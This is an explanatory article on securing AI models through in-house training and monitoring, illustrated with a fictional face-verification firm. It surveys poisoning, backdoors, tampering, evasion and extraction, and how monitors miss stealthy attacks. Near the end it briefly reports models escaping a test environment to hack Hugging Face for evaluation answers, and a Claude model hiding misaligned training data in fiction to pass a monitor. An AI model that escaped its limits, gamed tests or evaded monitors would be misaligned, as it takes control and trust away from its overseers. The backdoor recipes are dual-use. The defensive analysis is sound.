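# Keeping AI models in-house and monitoring them around the clock as a security practice

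## What the practice is and which attacks it is meant to stop

Some AI providers develop and train their most security-critical models themselves instead of buying them. They then monitor those models around the clock while customers use them, looking for departures from expected performance.

The practice combines control over training, which aims to keep attackers out of the model, with monitoring, which aims to detect those who get in anyway. A company can do either without the other, for example by monitoring a model it bought or by training a model carefully and never monitoring it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) counts a secure build process and monitoring in production as two layers of a defence that also needs others, such as rigorous testing.

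A *provider* is the organisation that offers an AI model, or a service built on one, and is responsible for its behaviour. An *in-house model* is one whose training and operation the provider controls itself. Companies use the term both for models they train from scratch and for models they adapt by further training a *base model* that someone else trained. An adapted model may inherit whatever its original trainer put into it, so "in-house" means little unless the provider also says how the model began.

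### A fictional company

Larkfield is an invented identity-verification company. Banks and other clients send it a selfie and a photograph of an identity document, and its model decides whether the two show the same person. Larkfield handles 100,000 checks a day and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. Its staff audit 500 random checks a day to find the right answers.

That 2% includes two kinds of error. The model sometimes rejects a genuine customer, who is annoyed and tries again, and sometimes accepts an impostor, who can then open an account in another person's name. The second kind makes the model security-critical. OWASP's *General controls*, part of an AI security guide from a non-profit software security foundation, observes that in some systems the model's behaviour is itself the access control, so its correctness becomes a security matter. Larkfield's clients can tolerate errors that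 occur more or less at random, but an attacker who can cause the model to accept an impostor on demand can open fraudulent accounts at any bank that relies on the company.

### How a model comes into use

A model like Larkfield's begins as a program containing millions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. The training data are photographs of faces, labeled to show which ones are of the same person. The training program runs some of these examples through the model, compares the answers with the labels, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, and the final weights determine how the model behaves.

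The US standards agency, in NIST (2025), calls everything up to this point the training stage. In the deployment stage that follows, the model receives new cases without labels. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes how face verification software finds the face in each picture, aligns it to a standard position, corrects for differences such as pose and lighting, and turns the result into a list of numbers that characterises the face. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) uses a model that reduces each picture to 512 such numbers. If f(x) is the list that the model computes from picture x, the system outputs "same person" when the distance between f(selfie) and f(document photo) is smaller than a threshold ε. Engineers choose this threshold, which is not part of the weights.

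To deploy the model, Larkfield copies the weights to its live servers and adds code that receives pictures and returns answers. A chatbot's provider would also store a *system prompt* there, the written instructions that accompany every user's message. Because phone cameras improve and governments redesign passports, Larkfield retrains the model from time to time, perhaps on pictures from its own live checks, and replaces the old version. Each update repeats the whole sequence and reopens every point where an attacker could have entered before.

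Much of the material used to build AI systems comes from outside the developer's organization. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, divides it into datasets, pretrained models and code libraries. As an example of how much developers rely on it, Lohn notes that when Google rebuilt its translation product on neural networks, the team's own code shrank from 500,000 lines to 500, while TensorFlow, the library it used, had 2.5 million. Lohn thinks it is virtually impossible for a developer to work out who has shaped all the components.

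### Where each attack enters

| Attack | What it is | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves | Collection, labelling or storage of the data, at a supplier or at the provider |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker | Training data, training code, or a base model from outside |
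| Tampering with weights or instructions | Changing the stored numbers, or the settings and written instructions around them | The model file or its surroundings, before or after deployment |
| Evasion attack | An input crafted to make an unaltered model err | The live input |
| Model extraction | Copying a model's abilities by sending it many queries and training on the answers | Live queries and their answers |

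Lohn's simplest example of **data poisoning** is a data collector who labels a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". A model that trains on it will tend to make the same mistake. At Larkfield the equivalent would be a contractor who labels pictures of two different people as the same person. The attacker need not work at Larkfield. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists data in storage, data in transit and data still at the supplier as targets, and adds that anyone who uses a live service can poison its training data if the provider trains on live data. OWASP considers poisoning that spoils the model's answers to everyday inputs relatively easy to detect, because the damage shows up in regular use.

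A **backdoor** avoids that. The attacker ties the misbehaviour to a *trigger*, which is a word, pattern or feature that ordinary inputs lack. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) demonstrates an attack in which the trigger is the attacker's own face. Whenever that face appears in one of the two pictures being compared, the model outputs "same person". The attacker can therefore pass as any user, including people who enrolled after the attack was planned. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) puts the success rate above 90%, with 94% accuracy on untainted pictures. It also notes that the experiment let the attacker design and train the whole network, which fits a dishonest supplier or a corrupt insider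 much better than an outsider who slips a few pictures into a dataset.

Companies like Larkfield often run a second model to check that the selfie shows a live person and not a photograph. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor in such a check so that it would accept one chosen fake. In one of their tests, the fake got through every time, while the check's average error rate fell from 2.56% to 1.98%. The poisoned pictures looked almost identical to clean ones. But the attack used a poison injection rate of 60%, and replacing that much data unnoticed would be very hard unless the attacker controlled the dataset.

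**Tampering** changes a finished model directly, without any training. Zehavi and colleagues altered only the last layer of a face-recognition model, using a simple calculation that required only some pictures of the people they wanted it to confuse. The altered model then identified the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Its accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05% in most of the experiments. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as requiring control over the live input as well as the training data, because someone has to add the trigger. In this attack, the two people only have to show their own faces. The researchers had in mind an attacker who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again as an improved version, but an intruder with write access to Larkfield's model file could make the same edit.

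Attackers can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers changes to the logic around a live model and to stored system prompts. Larkfield's model has no system prompt, but it does have the threshold ε, and an intruder who raises it will let more pairs of strangers through.

In an **evasion attack**, the attacker manipulates the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Kilany and Mahfouz describe pictures with changes too small for people to notice, which lead the system to accept the attacker as a different, legitimate user. Other attackers hold a mask or a replayed video up to the camera. Training in-house does not prevent these attacks, and keeping the model secret only partly protects against them, because attackers can craft their pictures on another model and hope they also fool the target. According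 to OWASP's *Input threats*, preparing an attack this way requires no queries to the target.

In **model extraction**, an attacker uses many queries to copy a model. An attacker with a client account at Larkfield could submit many pairs of faces, record the answers and train a copy on them. Besides exposing trade secrets, the copy lets the attacker rehearse evasion attacks without rate limits or alarms. OWASP suggests watching for series of inputs that look systematic, such as very uniform ones or ones that cover every kind of possible input. Larkfield's error rate would not reveal the attack, because the model would keep answering other clients as before.

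### Why ordinary software security misses them

Ordinary software security looks for malicious code, known flaws and intruders, and some attacks on AI are of this kind. For example, a model file can carry malware that runs as soon as someone loads it. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence against this.

A poisoned model is hard to detect because its file holds numbers, just as a clean model's does, and the harmful rule (if the trigger is present, do what the attacker wants) lies somewhere in their combined effect. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line, but a model has "no code to review", as OWASP puts it, and people cannot interpret its weights by looking at them. Testing on normal cases does little to help because those cases lack the trigger, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test. A digital signature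 shows only that nobody has changed the file since the provider signed it, so it does not reveal poison introduced during training.

Evasion and extraction fall further outside the usual defences because the attacker does not have to break in and can use the service much as a customer would. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack formal proofs of security under stated conditions, which much of modern cryptography has, so most defences are used because they appear to work. Ordinary security is still necessary, since a stolen administrator's password remains one of the simplest ways to reach the weights.

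### What "monitoring" refers to

Providers use "monitoring" for at least three activities. *Performance monitoring* repeatedly measures a deployed model's accuracy, error rates or output patterns and compares them with a *baseline*, the record of its normal performance. Service monitoring tracks response times, failed requests and overloaded servers to check whether the system is up. Security monitoring checks the computers for signs of intruders, such as odd logins and altered files.

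In conventional software, "performance" refers to speed and capacity, but for AI models, as OWASP explains, it refers to correct behaviour. "Security monitoring" is ambiguous too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, uses it to mean monitoring for attacks on the AI system and misuse of it, not just attacks on the computers it runs on. The paper separates this from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistent. A European standard already asks for monitoring, so it matters which kind a provider has in mind, since a model can accept every impostor even when the service has perfect uptime.

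Suppose an intruder logs in to Larkfield's servers and replaces the weights with an edited copy. Service monitoring won't detect this, because the service stays up. Security monitoring may detect the login or the changed file. Performance monitoring will detect the change only if the new weights shift the figures it measures. If the same flaw had come from a dataset that Larkfield bought, there would have been no login to detect, and only performance monitoring could have revealed it.

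To measure accuracy, a provider needs the right answers, and live traffic does not come with them. Larkfield learns that it has accepted an impostor only when the victim complains weeks later, if at all. Rao and colleagues report that this problem is general, and that true answers for live cases often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Providers have two substitutes. A *reference set* is a fixed, secret collection of inputs with known correct answers, which the provider runs through the live model at intervals. It gives quick results, but only for the kinds of case that someone thought to include. An *audit sample* is a random selection of live cases that people check for the true answer, like Larkfield's 500 a day. It reflects the real traffic, but human checking is slow and expensive.

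The figures also move when nobody is attacking. *Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, whether or not an attacker caused it. A new phone camera can cause it. Setting alarms to react to every small change will therefore produce false alarms, while loosening them lets attackers do more without being noticed. A *stealthy attack* avoids setting off alarms by keeping the measured figures within their normal range. OWASP rates frequent testing as an effective way to detect lasting changes from poisoning, but typically unsuitable for backdoors, which attackers often design to pass such tests. The holder of a master key would need only a handful of Larkfield's 100,000 daily checks, and his face would not be in the reference set.

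## Deciding which models to build in-house

A provider can obtain a model in four ways, which differ in how many outsiders could tamper with it. The quickest is to call a supplier's model over the internet, which for Larkfield would mean sending each pair of pictures to the supplier's servers and receiving an answer. Larkfield could instead download a supplied model and run it on its own machines, if the model is *open-weight*, meaning that its developer publishes the weights. It could also adapt such a model to its own pictures, or train one from scratch, starting from random weights.

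| Option | Who could tamper with the model | What the provider can inspect | Money and skill | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a supplier's model | The supplier's staff, its own suppliers and intruders on its servers, at any time | Only inputs and answers | A fee for each use; little skill | Little, since suppliers sell their strongest public models this way |
| Run a supplied model | Whoever trained it or altered the file before the download; later, anyone who can reach the provider's servers | The weights, but rarely the training data | Servers, and engineers to run them | For general-purpose models, some months of progress |
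| Adapt a base model | Everyone who could tamper with a supplied model, and anyone who can reach the provider's training data or code | The weights and the further training, but rarely the original training | Servers, labelled data, a short training run and people who can manage it | Some months of progress in general ability, often with a gain on the provider's own task |
| Train from scratch | The provider's staff, its data suppliers, the writers of its code libraries, and intruders | Data, code, random numbers and weights | The most of both: a large dataset, long training runs and specialists | A great deal for a chatbot, perhaps none for a narrow task |

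Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models called over the internet can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the small piece of text by which suppliers charge. This figure compares suppliers' fees, so a company can't use it alone to estimate what it would save by running a model itself, since it would also have to pay for servers and engineers.

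The loss of capability is easier to estimate, at least for general-purpose models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. The gap may be smaller on some work. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic ability, meaning the ability to carry out tasks in many steps. But Larkfield's model only compares faces, and the company can infer little about that task from a few months' lag in hacking or office work. A shortage of labelled photographs is a more likely problem for Larkfield.

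### The case for training a model oneself

Whoever trains a model can decide how it behaves on inputs that the buyer will never think to test. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration. In its scenario, a customer who lacks the computers to train a network chooses the number and size of its layers, then sends this design and the training data to a contractor, who returns the weights. The customer accepts the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on labelled examples that the contractor never sees. The contractor may otherwise do anything, including adding false data, changing the training procedure or setting the weights by hand.

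A dishonest contractor cannot attach a separate trigger detector because the customer has fixed the network's design, so the same weights must both classify ordinary inputs and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this by copying some training pictures, adding a trigger to the copies, labelling them wrongly and training the network on the copies and originals together. They tested the method on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the corner as the trigger. The network mislabelled over 99% of the digits with the trigger. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained network.

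They then used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. It was meant to make the network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with a sticker read as speed-limit signs |
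|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who had asked for 87% accuracy would have accepted all three networks. But the averages hide that the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, while the untampered network recognised 88.3%. A customer who compared the two class by class would have become suspicious, but customers who outsource training rarely have an untampered copy to compare with.

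The same paper also tests whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts the model. Gu and colleagues acted as a company that downloads the American network and retrains it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. They kept the early layers, which pick out shapes, and retrained the last three on clean pictures. The network adapted from an original without a backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the sticker. The one adapted from the backdoored original scored 74.9% and 61.6%, so it would have looked like the better network in a test that used only clean signs.

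The researchers multiplied by 20 the input weights of the neurons that reacted to the sticker. This reduced accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version. After retraining, the backdoor was cruder than the original. It made the network err more often, whereas a fraudster at Larkfield needs one particular error, "same person". The simulated customer also left most of the network unchanged, and more thorough retraining might have weakened the backdoor further. The experiment shows that adapting a model on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor.

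### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even careful testing can fail to find the trigger. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly charge applicants to tell each one how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

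The proof relies on *digital signatures*, which software companies use to certify their updates. The signer has a secret key, which can produce a signature for any message, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. An attacker can turn this into a backdoor as follows.

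1. The attacker starts with an honest model h and treats every input as two parts, (m, z). Here z consists of details too small to matter. In a photograph, z might be the last binary digit of the brightness of certain pixels, and m everything else.
2. The attacker builds a component into the model that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If it is not, the altered model gives the same answer as h. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker chose.
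4. To use the backdoor, the attacker takes any picture, computes the signature of m with the secret key, and writes it in place of z. The picture looks the same to a person.

To catch the altered model, a tester has to find an input on which it differs from h. Every such input contains a valid signature, so finding one deliberately would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Suppose a signature has 256 binary digits and each message has only one valid signature. If Larkfield ran its 100,000 checks a day for a thousand years, the probability that even one picture carried a valid signature by chance would be below one in 10^60. The altered model is therefore exactly as accurate as h on any test the company can run.

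An inspector with *white-box* access can read the model's weights, rather than only send inputs and read answers (*black-box* access). This might reveal that the model contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide, but the inspector still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor because the model holds only the public key. The attacker can also protect the backdoor against retraining. The researchers prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one more layer and a similar size, so that the usual training method leaves every weight unchanged. A company adapting a base model would notice if the whole network refused to learn, but an attacker could try to freeze only the part that checks signatures.

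Their stronger result is a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It covers much simpler models. The main example has one hidden layer, with the formula

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

in which the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training adjusts only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. The rigged gᵢ look random, but all of them have a hidden relation to a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

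To tell rigged numbers from honestly drawn ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that is as hard as those underlying post-quantum cryptography. A second construction, for a simple network of a different type, relies on a different hard problem. Both require the random first layer to stay as the attacker drew it. Face-matching networks have many layers, and training normally changes them all, so the result, as it stands, does not apply to Larkfield's model. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

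The proof is narrower than the word "undetectable" suggests. It limits what defenders can learn from inputs they choose themselves and, for the simple networks, from inspecting the model, but not what they can learn by observing an attack. When a fraudster submits a signed picture, Larkfield receives it and the model gives the wrong answer, but a person who looks at the two photographs can see that they show different people. An engineer who had found the public key could also search stored pictures for valid signatures. For the one-layer network, subtracting a single original from its altered copy would reveal the secret vector.

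The proof also assumes an attacker who controls the training or handles the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could hide a backdoor as well by poisoning data alone, because statistical methods can find the traces. The best argument for training a security-critical model in-house is that it takes training away from the only people who could plant a backdoor this well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

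A buyer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. One method, *smoothing*, adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. A tiny change to a picture then has almost no effect, whatever the model's trainer intended. This is guaranteed only for changes much smaller than the noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger change, or encode the signature so that it survives the smoothing. Smoothing would do nothing against the master key described earlier, where the trigger is an entire face.

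The customer could also require the contractor to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program. The proof would have to cover the random numbers too, which the customer could supply, for example, and producing it takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It helps only a customer who already knows exactly which program to run, and who therefore has the skill to train in-house and lacks only the machines.

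### What happens when a supplier withdraws

Even an honest supplier can do damage by cutting off supply. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the order required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide. The government acted after reviewing a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

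On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide from 1 July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first major use of US export controls directly against AI models instead of chips or other hardware. Customers had not caused the order and had no time to prepare for it. If Larkfield had depended on a model that was unavailable for those 19 days, it would have had to handle 1.9 million checks another way.

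Downloading a model removes this danger, since nobody can switch off a copy on Larkfield's own servers, but Larkfield would still depend on the developer for new versions. Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese developer Z.ai, has described openness as necessary "right now" to get people to use its models, according to Lawfare, which suggests a commercial decision that Z.ai could reverse. Replacing a model can also be slow. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could switch away from most others almost immediately.

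The chain of suppliers in identity verification is already long. Trend Micro, a security company, drew a diagram of the firms that sell identity checks, the integrators that build those checks into other products, and their customers. It includes large banks, airlines, casinos, car-rental companies and the UN refugee agency. Trend Micro compiled the diagram from public information on the sellers' websites and warns that it may be inaccurate or out of date, and that some customers may buy only document scanning. Even so, it illustrates how a bank could rely on a face-matching model without knowing who trained it. If Larkfield bought its model, all its clients would depend on one more supplier.

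### The case for buying

A company of Larkfield's size may have only a few people who understand model security, while a large AI supplier can afford whole teams. If Larkfield protects its own training badly, it replaces the risk from a supplier it has reason to distrust with the risk from intruders and its own insiders. A good supplier may well be the safer choice, but customers have to take its security largely on trust, and even large suppliers can have serious security failures. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open models that many developers download. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models were looking for the answers to their own evaluation tests, and Hugging Face detected and stopped them. It did this with the Chinese open model GLM 5.2, so a model that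 anyone can download was good enough for urgent security work.

Many companies that advertise an in-house model still depend on a supplier. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and said it could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the company later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Anysphere disclosed this only after an independent developer had identified the base model. Customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models, or to know whose training the product relied on, could not have learned about Kimi from the product's name.

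Composer 2 is one of the cases in an investigation that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). The chairs compare Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that the models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

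Uren agrees that the United States needs better open models of its own but finds the discussion of security "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system probably contains hidden risks and that companies should plan for them wherever a model comes from. The signature backdoor supports his argument, since a trainer in any country could plant it. The chairs could answer that a model's origin still affects who has a motive to plant a backdoor and which government can pressure the developer.

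Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to a Rest of World article by Viola Zhou, summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are designed to escape tests. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* cites a related finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Whether or not anyone intended this, the security of the model's code depends on a feature of the input that few testers would think to vary.

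Airbnb, one of the companies in the investigation, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Airbnb said in a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that its arrangements keep data separate and protected. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But it doesn't change anything the developer trained into the weights.

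DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes, treats the models' answers as untrusted and relies on several overlapping safeguards. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it confirms that DoorDash has the file that the developer published. This check is worth doing because altering an open-weight model is cheap. The chairs' report puts the cost of stripping most of the safeguards from one Chinese model at $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a hash, like a signature on the file, offers no protection if the developer planted a backdoor. Treating answers as untrusted is a better defence against that, but it requires some other check that can reject a bad answer. DoorDash can test a suggested action before carrying it out, but Larkfield often has no such step because the model's answer is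 itself the decision.

Cursor has gone further and told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The chairs acknowledge that companies chose these models for lower costs, easier customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers, in a July letter to DoorDash quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). The withdrawal of Anthropic's models a few weeks earlier had shown the risk of that reliance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The most useful to a provider's customers is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from, which would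 have identified the model behind Composer 2 on the day of its release.

### How Larkfield could decide

A provider can make the choice separately for each model by asking four questions:

1. What could an attacker gain by choosing one of the model's answers?
2. Would anything else catch that answer before it did harm?
3. How long could the company manage if the supplier withdrew?
4. Could the company train a model that is nearly as accurate, and protect the training?

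Suppose Larkfield uses four models: the face matcher, the check that the selfie shows a live person, a program that reads the text on identity documents, and a chatbot that answers clients' questions.

An attacker who controls the face matcher can open accounts in other people's names at any client. Nothing later in the process reliably catches the error, and the company could not operate for even a day without the model. Larkfield should therefore train it from scratch if it can. To find out, it should train a trial version and compare it with the best model on the market on the same pictures. The managers should decide beforehand how much accuracy they would give up. Nobody can calculate the probability of a backdoor that tests cannot find, and a limit set after the results will tend to fit whatever the company already wanted to do. If a bought model gets 2% of checks wrong and the managers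 accept at most 200 extra errors a day, the trial version may get up to 2.2% wrong. It would fail at 2.5%, which means 500 extra errors a day.

In that case Larkfield should adapt a base model, preferably one whose developer discloses the training data, and tell its clients which one it used. It should still assume that the model may contain a backdoor, even if scans find none. If it trains a model from scratch instead, the main dangers will come from the pictures it buys and from its own staff.

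The face matcher won't stop an attacker who gets a photograph of the victim past the live-person check, because the matcher will correctly find that the photograph and the victim's document show the same person. Larkfield should therefore treat the live-person check like the face matcher. If it has to buy either, it should at least avoid buying both from the same supplier.

Larkfield can, by contrast, use a supplied model for the document reader. Passports contain check digits that expose many reading errors, and clients can usually check the output against the name and date of birth that the customer gave them. Larkfield can download the model, record the file's hash and run it on its own servers, with a second model ready as a replacement.

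For the chatbot, calling a supplier's model over the internet is good enough, as long as the model can't see customers' pictures or change the result of a check. If the supplier withdrew the model for 19 days, Larkfield's staff would have to answer more questions themselves. This would change if someone later connected the chatbot to the verification system so that it could reopen failed checks, because an attacker would then have a reason to control it. Larkfield would need to go through the four questions again before making that connection.

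## Protecting the training when it is done in-house

If Larkfield trains its face matcher from scratch, it no longer depends on whoever trained a base model. But it still buys photographs, downloads software that strangers wrote and lets several employees change the result. An employee who controls the training could even plant a backdoor that no practical test can find.

### Bought and collected data

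Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is a huge amount to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch.

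The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models received more text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

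The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers measured the attack's success by *perplexity*, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably damaged, and the increases exceeded 200. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

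The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues adapted finished models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused.

The gibberish backdoor is more disruptive than dangerous, and the study did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. More complicated misbehaviour may also require more poisoned documents. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

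The figure of 250 may not apply to face matching. The master-key backdoor described earlier used 1% of the training data, which would be 100,000 pairs if Larkfield trained on ten million. But if 250 poisoned pairs were enough, Larkfield's staff would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one by inspecting 1,000 of the ten million at random. For a 95% chance, they would have to inspect about 120,000 pairs, which would take 240 days at the pace of the company's daily audit, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned pair when they saw it.

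Software can inspect all ten million, and most such filters look for examples that don't fit the rest. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested what happens when the attacker expects a filter. They studied *regression* models, which predict a number such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker chooses poisoned examples that maximise

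α · L − (1 − α) · R

where L is the error that the poison causes in the trained model and R is an estimate of how conspicuous the poison is. An attacker with α = 1 cares only about damage. At α = 0.1, staying hidden matters most, so each example does less harm and the attacker needs more of them.

The researchers used four datasets, on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, and poisoned up to 45% of the training examples. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors and retrains on those. This works when poisoned examples are rare. Once there are enough of them, the model shifts towards them, the clean examples have the larger errors, and TRIM discards the clean ones instead. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned examples when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though the researchers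 had given it the exact number to remove. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the older defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, fits a model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for each example. The square of that margin is the sum of the noise in the data and the model's uncertainty about its own weights. Poison that conflicts with honest data increases the noise, which widens the margin. BayesClean rejects examples that lie too many margins away from the prediction, and it doesn't need an advance estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It did better than most of the other defences once the poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, and was competitive at lower levels. All the defences had more trouble protecting neural networks than linear models.

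One corrupt supplier can exceed a poisoning rate of 20–30% if Larkfield buys a third of its pictures from each of three suppliers. The company could not simply run BayesClean on the pictures, because BayesClean needs numerical labels and a face matcher learns from the labels "same person" and "different people". The experiment still shows that a filter may do harm, so before relying on one, Larkfield should plant known errors in a copy of its data and check that a model trained with the filter is better than one trained without it. Another defence in the study, DUTI, compares the data with a small set that the provider trusts, and it did well on three of the four datasets. For the loans, the trusted set was only 3% of the size of the training data. Larkfield could make such a set by photographing volunteers itself.

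### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on material that other models produced. For example, Larkfield might buy computer-generated faces because it has too few passport photographs of very old people. The research on this so far is mostly about text, but it casts doubt on judging training data one example at a time, which developers also do with pictures.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developer's intentions. The data had to pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses for its own training. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

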